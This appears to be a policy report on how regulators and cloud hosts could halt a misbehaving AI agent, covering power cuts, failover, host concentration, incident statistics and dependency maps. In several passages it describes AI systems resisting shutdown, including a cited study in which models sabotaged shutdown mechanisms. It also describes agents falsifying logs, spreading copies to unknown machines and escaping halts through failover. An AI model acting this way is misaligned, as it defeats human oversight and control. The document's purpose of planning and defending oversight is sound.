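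The estimate assumes that the whole data centre keeps running. A single eight-chip server, which is enough to run a strong open-weight model, uses only about 10 kilowatts. If an uncooperative operator, or an agent with control of the building's systems, switched off everything else, the same fuel could in principle last for years, even with a large generator running inefficiently at low load. The generator would need maintenance long before then. Still, waiting for the fuel to run out works less well against a small system that only needs to keep running than against one that uses a lot of power.

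Some AI data centres make much of their own electricity. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, partly powered its first Memphis data centre with gas turbines when it opened in 2024. Cutting such a site's grid connection would remove only some of its power, so officials would also have to get the gas supplier to stop supplying it.

Backup systems sometimes fail. At Google's British data centre in October 2026, the generators never started, and the servers went down when the batteries ran out. Such failures are far too unlikely for anyone to base a halt on one, and the operator would be working to fix the fault.

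### Switching off the power inside the building

A host can turn off a machine without the utility's help by cutting the power on the servers' side of the batteries and generators, where no backup will take over. Many racks have power strips that staff can control remotely, one socket at a time. Most servers also contain a small separate computer that can turn off the main one, even if the main one's operating system has frozen. If neither works, a technician can unplug the server. Some computer rooms have an emergency button that cuts power to all the equipment, including the supply from the batteries, so that firefighters can work safely. Other rooms don't have one because people kept pressing such buttons by accident.

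Unplugging the server inside the data centre avoids most of the problems with cutting power from the grid. It is fast, needs no change in the law when the host owns the equipment and is willing to act, and can stop one server in a building with thousands. It would also have worked during the Amazon outage of October 2025, when AWS's ordinary commands to stop a virtual machine may have been waiting for a lease, because a technician who knew which physical server to unplug would not have needed one. However, it would also have stopped other customers' virtual machines on the same server and erased anything in its memory that could explain the agent's behaviour.

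Cutting the electricity depends on someone at the site being willing and able to act. In the Brown paper's hypothetical case, the agent runs on leased space in a shared data centre. The building's owner controls the main power, while the tenant controls the servers in a locked cage and may see nothing wrong because the logs have been falsified. The owner could cut power to the cage, but would be breaking its contract on a stranger's word. A court order could settle the matter in a few hours or days. If the agent had broken into the building's management system, staff could not trust the remote switches either, and would have to disconnect the power by hand.

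Cutting electricity also fails when the host does not know which machine to unplug. The person cutting the power may have to follow the agent from one server to the next unless they disable failover first. As Axios puts it, "There's no single plug to pull", because the strongest AI systems run across many computers.

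## Does concentration make a halt easier or harder?

The table compares four outages with five deliberate stops. For an outage, "identify" means finding the cause and "execute" means applying the main fix. Each time covers only its own step unless the entry gives another starting point. "Unknown" means nobody has published the time, and a dash means the case did not involve that step.

| Case | Detect | Identify | Authorise | Execute | Restore | Who acted | What kept running |
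|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud outage, June 2025 | 2 min or less | About 8 min | Unknown | 30 min | About 7 h | Google | Rented machines |
| AWS outage, October 2025 | Almost at once | 50 min | Unknown | 1 h 47 min | About 12 h | AWS | Machines already started |
| Cloudflare outage, 18 November 2025 | Unknown | About 2 h 10 min from the start | Unknown | About 50 min | About 2 h 40 min | Cloudflare | OpenAI's API |
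| Cloudflare outage, 5 December 2025 | 3 min | Within 21 min | Within the same 21 min | 1 min | — | Cloudflare | Sites on newer software |
| Two Claude models, June 2026 | About 2 days from release | — | About 1 day | 4 h 38 min | Almost 19 days | US government, Anthropic, its hosts | Other Claude models |
| Hugging Face's lockout, July 2026 | Unknown, at most 2½ days | 7 days after the lockout | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Hugging Face | The agents, at OpenAI |
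| OpenAI's stop, July 2026 | 8 days from the break-in | About 1 day | 5 h 34 min | 10 days | — | OpenAI | One overlooked model version |
| Parler, January 2021 | Unknown | — | 3 days from the Capitol attack | 1 to 2 days' notice | 5 weeks, at a new host | AWS | None of Parler |
| Unit 8200, 2025 | Unknown | — | 7 weeks from the news report | Unknown | — | Microsoft | The ministry's other services |

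In the deliberate stops, deciding usually took longer than the technical work. Microsoft took seven weeks to decide, while Anthropic may have needed little more than an hour to remove two models. OpenAI was the exception because its staff overlooked a model version and didn't find it until ten days later.

Nine cases can't settle whether concentration makes a halt easier. Companies publish detailed timelines mainly for large failures, so the cases aren't a fair sample. None of them includes both a system on one host and a similar system spread over many. The cases are more useful for checking whether the arguments on each side describe things that really happen.

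### Why recovery time is a poor guide to a halt

Google's 40 minutes is a poor estimate of how long Google would need to halt an AI system, because an outage may be easier to notice. Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Arent Enough*, calls Google's diagnosis fast but adds that a worldwide failure was sure to attract attention quickly. An agent that is quietly copying files may look like any other paying customer.

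Everyone also wants a broken service restored, so engineers can repair it without a court order. But a halt takes a working service away from its users, so somebody has to be willing to defend the decision.

A halt may also need to be more complete than a server recovery, which is nearly finished once a company has restored 99% of its servers. Stopping 99% of an agent's copies may achieve little if the other 1% can carry on the damage.

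These differences suggest that a halt takes longer than a recovery, but another difference suggests the opposite. Most of the October outage consisted of restarting things, such as clearing queues and reconnecting new machines, and someone who only wants machines to stop can skip nearly all of that. There is therefore no simple way to convert a recovery time into a halt time. Outage timelines are better evidence of how fast an operator can change many machines at once, and of whether its tools still work when other systems are failing.

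### Fewer firms to call

The simplest argument for concentration is that a halt requires contacting fewer organizations. By contrast, Perez recounts that containing the Conficker worm, a program that began copying itself between computers in November 2008, took antivirus companies, firms that register internet names, and service providers. The body that coordinates internet names brought them together, and all of them were volunteers. One participant later recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do", because members would have left.

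Perez contrasts this with stops that work through a hub. In 2014, the European Union's top court ruled that search engines must, under certain conditions, remove links from the results for a person's name. Someone embarrassed by an old newspaper notice could go to Google instead of every website that carried it. The notice would stay online, but far fewer people would find it. A large cloud company could be a similar hub, since one order to it can affect thousands of customers. But the company then has to judge what to remove, as Google does with each request about a name.

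A small number of firms can also verify each other more easily. Perez points out that each additional party that can order a stop is another one an impostor can imitate. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. Three cloud companies and a dozen developers could keep a list of verified contacts, which would be much harder for several hundred small hosts.

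This argument relies on the number of firms in the market, but the difficulty of a halt depends on the firms behind the particular system. Three companies receive 61% of cloud spending, but Anthropic rents from all three and from several others. Perez lists at least six places where someone could halt an agent, from the model to the electricity supply. Even with no change in market concentration, one order to Google might cover most of these places if Google supplies the model and all the servers, but not if the agent's program runs on Microsoft's servers.

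When the largest hosts are all based in one country, that country's government has clearer jurisdiction over them. How far a court order reaches abroad is less certain. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that made Google remove certain links worldwide, while the EU's top court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. A German court that ordered Amazon to stop an agent might therefore be able to stop it on servers in Frankfurt but not on those in Virginia.

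### Known buildings and fast controls

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) make the argument about location in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Most of their paper is about a planned international halt to dangerous AI development, but an appendix covers emergencies such as a rogue AI system running in a data centre.

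If the system is only in data centres, they write, shutting it down is "relatively technically straightforward". If it has spread widely to other machines, such as personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest further research into turning off parts of the electricity grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, and very widespread cyberattacks.

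Their paper therefore proposes gathering AI chips into a small number of secure, registered data centres that inspectors could visit. They judge that tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres face no technical obstacle, but that moving the chips into registered sites would take significant effort. As of their July 2025 assessment, chips that reliably report their own location didn't exist even as working prototypes.

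The argument is sound, but it favours known locations more than concentrated ownership. Fifty companies with fifty registered buildings would meet MIRI's condition, while one company that rented extra capacity from landlords it didn't name would not. A halt also stops being easy once an agent can rent a server elsewhere, and a single eight-chip server can be enough to run it. Barnett and colleagues accept this and propose ways to slow the spread, including identity checks at cloud companies, financial services and websites where an agent could earn money.

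Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, makes a similar distinction. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes him as calling a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable, but a worldwide one "an almost impossible thing to do". He thought local measures could be enough for the incidents seen up to September 2026.

Large operators also have fast controls and people who know how to use them. Cloudflare can send a new setting to 90% of its servers within seconds, in data centres in hundreds of cities. A government might need weeks to reach the same number of independent operators. But the same system delivered the mistakes that took Cloudflare's customers offline in November and December 2025.

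Surfing Complexity offers a good answer to that objection. Systems will eventually behave in ways nobody expected, and engineers can respond better when they have more controls to adjust. Cloudflare says its kill switch helped in several incidents before it caused one, so a control can be worth having even if it occasionally breaks something.

### A small model of several hosts

A simple calculation shows how much the number of hosts matters. Suppose that *n* hosts each run copies of a system, and that a halt succeeds only if all of them act. Each host acts in time with probability *p*, and one host's failure has no bearing on the others. The chance that all of them act is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

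P(all act) = *p*ⁿ

| Number of hosts | *p* = 90% | *p* = 95% | *p* = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |

If each host is 95% reliable, moving from one host to five lowers the chance of a complete halt from 95% to about 77%. Each of the five would have to be 99% reliable to bring the chance back to 95%, which means cutting its failures by four fifths. A single host is more likely to achieve a complete halt than five 95% reliable hosts unless its own reliability is below about 77%.

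More hosts also make a halt slower, because it is complete only when the slowest one finishes. If each host takes an hour on average, and the times vary as random waiting times often do (an exponential distribution), the average time for the slowest of five is:

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 ≈ 2.3 hours

The model applies to copies that can replace one another. An agent that needs several companies at once is different, because losing service from any one of them may be enough to halt it. Engineers use the term "cut set" for a group of parts whose joint removal stops a system.

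### What a shared failure does to the numbers

The model's most doubtful assumption is that hosts fail independently. The hosts may all be waiting for the same instruction from the developer. They are also likely to see the same evidence, so if it doesn't persuade one host's lawyers, it probably won't persuade the others'. And companies that look separate can share equipment. On 12 June 2025, a Google outage disabled Cloudflare's emergency override for disconnecting employees' devices.

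Insurers have the same trouble. They rely on customers' losses being mostly unrelated, so that premiums from all customers can cover the few who suffer a loss. In *The State as Tenant*, a student essay on cloud risk, Commuri (2026) argues that the dominance of three providers breaks this assumption, because one failure can produce claims from many customers on the same day.

Suppose that each of five hosts is still 95% reliable, but that they all use the same login system. There is a 4% chance that it is down when someone orders the halt, and then none of them can act. When it works, each host acts with probability 0.95 ÷ 0.96, or about 99%, independently of the others. The results are:

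P(all five act) = 0.96 × (0.95 ÷ 0.96)⁵ ≈ 91%

P(none acts) ≈ 4%

With fully independent hosts, the chance of a complete halt was 77% and the chance of stopping nothing was 0.05⁵, about one in three million. The shared login system makes a complete halt more likely because failures now mostly happen together, but it also raises the chance of stopping nothing to one in 25.

Which of these matters more depends on the system. An agent that can keep running from any one host must be stopped at all five, so 91% is better than 77%. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice does harm roughly in proportion to its number of users. Stopping it at four of the five hosts would prevent most of the harm, so the main concern is being unable to stop it at any of them.

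In practice, a shared control may add a new way to fail without making hosts more reliable in other respects. If five independent hosts also gain a 4% chance of a shared fault, the chance of a complete halt drops from 77% to 74%. Shared controls also attract attackers. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malicious software designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, the devices meant to bring it to a safe stop. They discovered the software only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

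A host can lower this risk by keeping a second way to stop machines that shares no software with the first, even if that means sending a technician to the server. Small hosts also have faults, and often fewer people to fix them, but their faults are less likely to happen at the same time.

### Failover can undo a halt

A power cut stops servers, but the work on them may start again elsewhere. Google Cloud's report on the London power failure of October 2026 describes the "subsequent failover" of workloads from the zone that had lost electricity. Customers pay for this failover. If someone had cut the power to stop an agent, failover would have moved the agent to another building.

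Railways learned to treat stopping a train and keeping it stopped as separate tasks. In 2013, a parked, unattended freight train rolled away and derailed in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, causing a fire and explosions that killed 47 people. Perez notes that Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for holding a stopped train in place. For an AI system, the equivalent would be to turn off failover and automatic restarts before stopping the machines, and to keep both off until somebody approves bringing the system back.

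Concentration makes a halt easier when one company runs both the original machines and the spare ones. During the October outage, AWS's engineers turned off one kind of automatic failover by hand. AWS also planned to limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove through failover. A company that builds a failover system can evidently change how it behaves.

A halt is harder when a customer's own software moves work between companies. Amazon can turn off failover inside AWS, but it can't stop a customer from starting a new copy at Google. The customer can prevent this if it is willing. If it isn't, or if the agent has taken over the software that assigns the work, each host will see only a new job from a customer in good standing.

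### What a blunt halt would cost

Outages give some idea of the damage a clumsy halt could do. Parametrix's *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025) puts American companies' losses from the fourteen-and-a-half-hour outage in October at $500 million to $650 million, or about $34 million to $45 million an hour. Roughly 30% of the 7,000 online service providers Parametrix monitors had some disruption. Payment apps, games and restaurant ordering systems failed, and AWS says people who phoned call centres running on its service heard busy tones or silence.

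Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it has a reason to prefer large figures. Its estimate is still similar in size to the top of the range from CyberCube, which models cyber risk. Risk & Insurance's *AWS Outage Loss Estimates Range from $38M to $581M* reports that CyberCube expected insured losses towards the bottom of that range. Insured losses are only part of the total, and cyber policies often pay nothing for the first 8 to 12 hours. Insurance Business' *Amazon Web Services outage losses could reach $581M* reports CyberCube's estimate that the outage affected about 70,000 organisations, including more than 2,000 large ones. Even Parametrix's higher figure would average less than $10,000 per organisation, though the two firms counted different things.

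Faults in widely used software can cost much more. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled some 8.5 million Windows computers, and Commuri puts the total cost at about $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike only supplied a program that ran on those computers and didn't host them. A mistaken stop command sent through a similar program could do comparable damage, no matter how many companies owned the machines.

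Someone deciding on a halt could compare its cost, *C*, with the damage it would prevent, *D*, multiplied by the probability *q* that the danger is real. On money alone, the halt is worthwhile if:

*q* × *D* > *C*

If officials think there is a 10% chance that an agent is dangerous, and stopping it means losing a whole region at a cost of $575 million, the halt is worth it only if it would prevent more than $5.75 billion in damage if the agent is dangerous. If the host can isolate just one customer's machines at a cost of $100,000, that threshold falls to $1 million, even though the evidence is the same.

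The main answer to the objection that collateral disruption will deter hosts is that the outage figures describe the loss of a region, and almost nobody would halt an agent that way if they knew which machines it was on. None of the nine cases has a public record of a host holding back to protect other customers. OpenAI's staff let a test continue in June 2026 even though no hospital or bank depended on it, so people can hesitate for reasons other than protecting customers.

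The objection has more force when nobody knows where the agent is, because precise action is then impossible, and when customers can't survive an abrupt stop. Perez compares some systems to chemical plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because cutting the power could cause an explosion. Abruptly stopping an AI system that schedules ambulances could do harm that is hard to measure in money, so it might need a similar sequence, with people taking over the calls before the software stops.

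### Hosts with money at stake

A host that stops a large AI customer loses income, and may also own part of the customer. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where building one is trivial, because stopping a system hurts a company competitively and disrupts its operations.

Spreading the same work among smaller hosts might not make a halt easier. A small cloud company with one big AI tenant could go bankrupt if it cut that tenant off, while Amazon could absorb the loss. A host's reluctance probably depends more on how much of its income comes from the customer than on the host's size. Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's contracts, would face a much harder decision than AWS did when it dropped Parler.

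Market power could make a host more willing to shut down a misbehaving AI system. A small host known for cutting people off would lose customers to its rivals, but a dominant host's customers have fewer places to go. This helps in an emergency, but it is also worrying because the host could cut off a customer for bad reasons.

Amazon's warning about Fable 5 is the best evidence that a financial stake doesn't always keep a host quiet. But Amazon also competes with Anthropic, so this case can't show how a host behaves when all its interests favor staying quiet.

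### Perez's study of 1,400 incidents

Perez's research draws on a broader sample than nine well-known cases. He used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses that a nonprofit maintains. The May 2026 version had 1,480 incidents, going back to 2003. He used 80 to develop his questions and kept the other 1,400 for the study.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified the incidents separately. They first checked whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop had been feasible. Perez settled their disagreements with rules he fixed in advance, and decided the contested cases about agents and physical harm himself.

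Nothing stopped the system in 972 incidents, or 80%. The other 241 divide as follows.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency or official | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic technical cut-off | 32 |

Platforms and cloud providers made 14% of the stops, and they stopped the system in less than 3% of all the incidents. The category includes social networks and other platforms as well as cloud companies, so these figures are upper limits for hosts alone. Hosts have rarely stopped a harmful AI system, but most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes, false information and biased decisions, which a host has little chance of noticing, so the low numbers may not mean that hosts are unwilling to act.

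Perez found no incident in which a stop would have been impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had the means to stop the system and did not use it. Legal or institutional authority was missing in another 506, and technology in the remaining 126. A typical example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

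The pattern reversed for systems that act with little supervision. Technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 such cases. Of those 30, 15 involved vehicles, eight involved robots, one involved some other system, and only six involved software agents. Six incidents are weak evidence for any claim about agents running in the cloud, and the database snapshot predates the attack on Hugging Face.

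The 80% also depends on a strict definition of a stop. In 2016, a security robot in a California shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez doesn't count this as a stop because the harm was already over. The database also misses most successful stops that drew no publicity.

Some of the classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also classified all harms from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as cases where the obstacle was a lack of legal authority. Someone who thought the main obstacle was that no software can reliably detect deepfakes would move many of the 506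 into the technical column.

Even allowing for large errors, the study suggests that the number of hosts is rarely the main obstacle. In over a third of the unstopped incidents, someone already had a usable way to stop the system, and having only three companies to contact doesn't help if nobody decides to contact them.

### When the developer cooperates

If the developer is willing to stop its own model, concentration among hosts makes only a modest difference, and how well each host has prepared matters more. Anthropic passed its instruction to three large clouds in June 2026, and five clouds would have required only two more messages.

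The model of several hosts still applies, because a host that misses the message leaves the system available. But the developer can usually see which hosts are still serving requests and contact them again, so the chance of success rises with time. If a system does harm slowly, a 77% chance of success on the first attempt may be acceptable.

### When the deployer refuses or doesn't know

Concentration can help much more when the firm running an agent won't stop it or hasn't noticed that it is misbehaving. The host is then the nearest independent party with control of the machines, and it can act without the agreement of the deployer or the agent. Not needing the agent's agreement has some value because models sometimes resist shutdown in tests. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, who ran thirteen models through more than 100,000 trials and found that some sabotaged a shutdown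 mechanism in up to 97% of runs. Those tests put unusual pressure on the models. In a benchmark with more realistic situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time.

A large host is easier to find than a small one, has staff on duty at night, and already has the tools to isolate a machine. But it probably also hosts the deployer's legitimate work, and a large deployer may be one of its best customers.

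An unaware deployer is easier to deal with than an unwilling one, if someone can identify it. In July 2026, that identification failed. With fewer hosts, there are fewer companies to ask, but each would still need a way to match a victim's evidence to one of its many customers.

### When copies are on unknown machines

Once a system has copied itself to unidentified machines, or a thief has copied it there, the concentration of the cloud market helps little. Even if five companies own 71% of the world's AI computing power, the remaining 29% is enough for an enormous number of eight-chip servers. The calculation with *p* and *n* no longer works either, because nobody knows *n*. A halt might stop every known copy but leave unknown copies running.

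Mark Nitzberg, who directs an AI research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall a method that wouldn't require finding the machines. Each data-centre chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would stop working if the message didn't arrive. Concentration among chip makers, rather than cloud providers, would make this more practical, since a few companies design nearly all the advanced chips.

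The idea has serious problems. Chips already in use don't have the feature, and Barnett and colleagues rate this kind of hardware control as far from ready. Whoever sent the messages could also stop every data centre that used the chips. If the sender had a fault like the one in Northern Virginia, hospitals and banks running on those chips could lose their computers a minute later.

For now, the better chance to halt a misbehaving AI system comes before its weights are copied elsewhere. A large host can protect the weights, limit which addresses a machine may contact, and notice when several hundred gigabytes leave its data center. A big company is probably better at this than a small one, though it also has more weights worth stealing. If those precautions fail, investigators have to search for the copies one at a time, and the owner of each machine they find may not know the copy is there.

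## What a regulator's map of dependencies would have to show

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT began failing within about 90 minutes of each other. SpaceXAI, the part of SpaceX that makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceX there, so the same fault may have disrupted Claude, but neither company confirmed this in the days that followed.

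A dependency map records which services, sites and suppliers a system needs in order to run or act. A regulator could use one to check those dependencies quickly. To halt a harmful system, officials could look up which components to switch off, whom to call, and which other customers would lose service.

### Three outages in one morning

The table uses Pacific time.

| | Claude | Grok | ChatGPT |
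|---|---|---|---|
| Trouble begins | 6:26 AM | About 6:30 AM | 7:43 AM |
| Service recovers | 9:16 AM | 10:07 AM | 8:17 AM, or 9:55 AM when OpenAI closed its record |
| Duration | 2 h 50 min | 3 h 37 min | 34 min, or 2 h 12 min |
| Company's explanation | An infrastructure issue | An outage in Memphis | A routing error |

The times for Claude come from Anthropic's status updates, which IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) reproduces. Ticong's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (2026) takes the length of Grok's outage from SpaceXAI's incident record. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports the three explanations.

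Sources give two end times for OpenAI's outage. OpenAI told reporters that it fixed the routing error at 8:17 AM, according to *Nobody Will Say Why Every Major AI Chatbot Suddenly Went Down Yesterday* (Landymore, 2026). But *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (Pulsetic, 2026), a copy of OpenAI's incident record, lists the problem as unresolved until 9:55 AM, and Xinhua mentions a second period of errors. Ticong calculated that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which is possible only if ChatGPT's problems continued after 8:17 AM. If they ended then, the overlap was 34 minutes.

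There is a fairly good case that Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. They failed within minutes of each other, and Anthropic is one of SpaceXAI's compute partners. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) quotes SpaceXAI's apology to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. An outage at one of the larger clouds seems an unlikely cause, since ITPro found that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had reported no downtime that day and that Cloudflare said its services were normal. The case for a shared cause is much weaker for ChatGPT, which failed over an hour later, and OpenAI gave a different explanation. People who couldn't use Claude or Grok may have moved to ChatGPT and added to its load, but OpenAI did not report this.

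Even "Memphis" could mean more than one site. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a data centre with over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes Musk as saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a second site, Colossus 2. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes Anthropic as having capacity at both. If Anthropic still had the whole of Colossus 1 in September, Grok was presumably running at Colossus 2, and the fault was either there or in something the two sites share. Someone who had to halt a system in Memphis would need to know which site it was running at.

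If the Memphis outage did affect Claude, it also gives a rough idea of how losing one host affects a system that runs on many. At first, customers got errors from at least seven Claude models. Two hours after the first notice, only two Claude models had errors, while Grok was still down. Anthropic could still run Claude, so an official who closed the Memphis site to stop Claude would probably have failed.

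### Working out what stops a service

Suppose a payroll company has an AI agent that answers its customers and corrects their payments. Copies of the agent run on host A and host B, and either host is enough. Everything the agent does also needs identity service I, which checks its credentials, and tool gateway G, a program that passes its commands to the payroll database and the bank. The agent can therefore act only if this condition holds:

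(A or B) and I and G

The condition fails if A and B both stop, if I stops, or if G stops. These are the service's minimal cut sets, written {A, B}, {I} and {G}. A cut set is minimal if removing only some of its components would not stop the agent. The set {A, I} is not minimal, because removing I alone would stop the agent. Removing only A does not stop the agent, because B takes over.

Reliability engineers find weak points in nuclear power stations by identifying cut sets, which are groups of components whose joint failure brings down the system. They worry most about cut sets with only one member, because a single fault is then enough. An official who wants to halt an AI agent should look for this kind of cut set, because stopping the agent would then take one phone call instead of several.

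Real AI services have components like I. In an undated incident report, OpenAI describes a settings update that kept one internal service from retrieving users' data. Logins and other requests then failed across ChatGPT, its programming tool Codex and the interface it sells to other companies. A list of OpenAI's products and hosts would not have shown that the products shared this dependency.

Closing I would stop the agent, but other companies may depend on I too. Suppose the components have these numbers of other customers, with no overlap:

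- host A: 4,000
- host B: 1,500
- identity service I: 60,000
- tool gateway G: 300

The payroll company also has a website that 200 employers use. It runs in the same accounts as the agent at A and B but doesn't need I or G. The collateral disruption, counted in organisations, would be:

| Cut set | Close the whole component | Act only on the agent's account or credentials |
|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 5,700 | 200 |
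| {I} | 60,000 | 0 |
| {G} | 300 | 0 |

An official without a map would probably start with the hosts, because their names are the easiest to find. Closing both would disrupt 5,700 organisations. Suspending only the agent's accounts there would disrupt 200, but the official would need the account names. Closing gateway G would be reasonable if nobody could work out which of its users was the agent. Closing I looks just as simple on a diagram, but it would be a terrible choice.

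A count of organisations gives a hospital the same weight as a games shop. If one of the gateway's 300 customers dispatches ambulances through it, closing the hosts might be safer than closing the gateway, even though more organisations would be affected. The map therefore has to show which customers are important and what they would use instead.

Blocking the agent at G is the easiest way to halt it, but its copies would keep running at both hosts and could look for another way to act. It would be sensible for the official to block the agent at G immediately, then isolate its machines at A and B from the network. The block would limit the harm while the official waits for both hosts to respond.

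### A copy that nobody recorded

Suppose an engineer put a test copy of the agent on host C and forgot about it. The map still shows only A and B. Whether each of the three cut sets still works depends on what the copy at C needs.

| What the copy on C needs | Stop {A, B} | Stop {I} | Stop {G} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both I and G | Fails | Works | Works |
| Only G, because it has a long-lived key | Fails | Fails | Works |
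| Neither, because it has its own route to the database and bank | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Stopping the hosts fails in every row, since the copy on C is enough to keep the agent going. In the last row, the true condition for the agent to act is:

C or ((A or B) and I and G)

The minimal cut sets are now {A, B, C}, {C, I} and {C, G}. All of them include C, so someone who doesn't know about C could halt the agent only by luck.

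A map is most reliable where it identifies a component that every copy has to pass through. Such a component can also reveal mistakes. If the official stops A and B and commands keep arriving at G, another copy must be running, and the records at G may show its address. In the last row, no commands would reach G, so the official might wrongly conclude that the halt had worked and might not learn of C until the bank called.

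Forgotten copies are a realistic problem, since OpenAI overlooked a model version on its own systems in July 2026.

### Fields the map would need

Officials could use a map with the following fields to answer in advance many of the questions that Feldgoise and colleagues want them to ask before ordering a halt.

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Every version in use, including those used only inside the developer | Staff stop one version and overlook another |
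| Hosts and sites | Who operates the computers, and in which building | Officials call the right company about the wrong site |
| Subcontractors | Landlords, network companies and others behind the host | The host cannot reach the machines without a firm nobody has called |
| Control-plane dependencies | What a stop command needs in order to work, and in which region | The command fails during an outage |
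| Credentials | What the agent can access, and who can cancel that access | A copy or leftover program carries on with a valid key |
| Failover rules | What restarts automatically, where, and who can turn that off | The halted work moves to another building |
| Critical users | Who could come to harm, and what they would use instead | A halt endangers patients, or fear of that delays it |
| Emergency contacts | Who is on duty at any hour, and how they recognise a genuine order | Nobody answers, or an impostor gives the order |
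| Last tested halt | The date, what staff stopped, how long it took and what kept running | A switch that worked last year no longer does |

Subcontractors are easy to leave out of the map because they go unnoticed until something breaks. On 23 July 2026, failed network maintenance at one of OpenAI's infrastructure providers disrupted traffic in and out of a region. After service began to recover, the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic disrupted it again. Errors continued on and off for 6 hours and 42 minutes, according to OpenAI (2026), which does not name the provider. An official trying to halt an agent in that region might have needed to call a company whose name only OpenAI and its suppliers knew.

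The failover field should record what actually happens as well as what the design intends. In one incident, maintenance at a cloud company disabled part of a database behind one of OpenAI's identity services. OpenAI (2026) reports that automatic failover did not move enough traffic to other regions, so engineers moved it by hand 38 minutes after the trouble started. Anyone relying on the written rules would have expected the traffic to move automatically. For officials trying to halt a system, the opposite mistake is more dangerous. They may believe that a service has no failover when an engineer has added some.

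That outage, on 19 July, also fell between the alert about OpenAI's runaway agents and the first attempt to stop them. OpenAI gives no sign that the outage and the incident were connected. But the people carrying out a halt may need the same login system as everyone else, and the map should show whether they do.

Officials would also need to search the map in reverse, because a victim such as Hugging Face starts with traces of an attack and needs to find out who is responsible. A useful map would let an investigator trace a network address to a host, then to the host's customer, then to the developer whose model the customer uses. Customer identity checks would help with the middle step, though in July the trail would have led first to Modal's innocent customer.

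### Europe's register of bank suppliers

Financial regulators have already tried something similar. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Each firm must keep a register of its contracts for computing and other IT services. The register lists the supplier, the kind of service, the part of the business that relies on it and the countries where the supplier stores and processes data. For their most important suppliers, firms also assess how hard each would be to replace and list its subcontractors, ranked by how far down the supply chain they are.

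Every year, national supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the EU's three financial supervisory authorities. The authorities combine them to find suppliers that a large part of the financial system depends on. Their first list of these critical providers, in November 2025, had 19 companies. It included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

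The data was poor at first. About 1,000 financial firms took part in a voluntary trial run in 2024, and the authorities ran 116 automatic checks on their registers. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all of them, though half of the others failed fewer than five. Missing mandatory information was a common fault. Reporting became compulsory in 2025, when firms had to correct registers that the reporting system rejected.

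The 2025 collection was good enough to produce the list of critical providers, but a halt requires a more complete map. Amazon still comes out near the top of the list if a few hundred banks omit a contract with it, whereas a halt can fail if the map of one AI system omits a single host. The automatic checks can't help much with this because they mostly test whether an entry is present, valid and consistent with other entries, so a register can pass all 116 checks and still leave out host C.

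A simple calculation shows how demanding a complete map is. Suppose a map has 20 entries, and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that they are all right is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

One map in three would contain a mistake, though not every mistake would cause a halt to fail. Raising the accuracy of each entry to 99.8% would bring the chance of a perfect map to about 96%. For the same effort, a regulator could probably get more from 20 tested entries than from 200 untested ones.

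DORA's register would need major additions to support a halt, because it covers contracts and a halt depends on what is running. Its 19 categories of service include three kinds of cloud computing but none for AI models, so a bank's contract for Claude could look much like its contract for an online calendar. The register has no fields for model versions, control-plane dependencies, an agent's credentials, failover between hosts or the last tested halt. It gives locations by country, which would not distinguish two buildings in Memphis, or even Memphis from Seattle. Its most useful parts are the chain of subcontractors and the record of which important business functions rely on each service, which would help officials find critical users.

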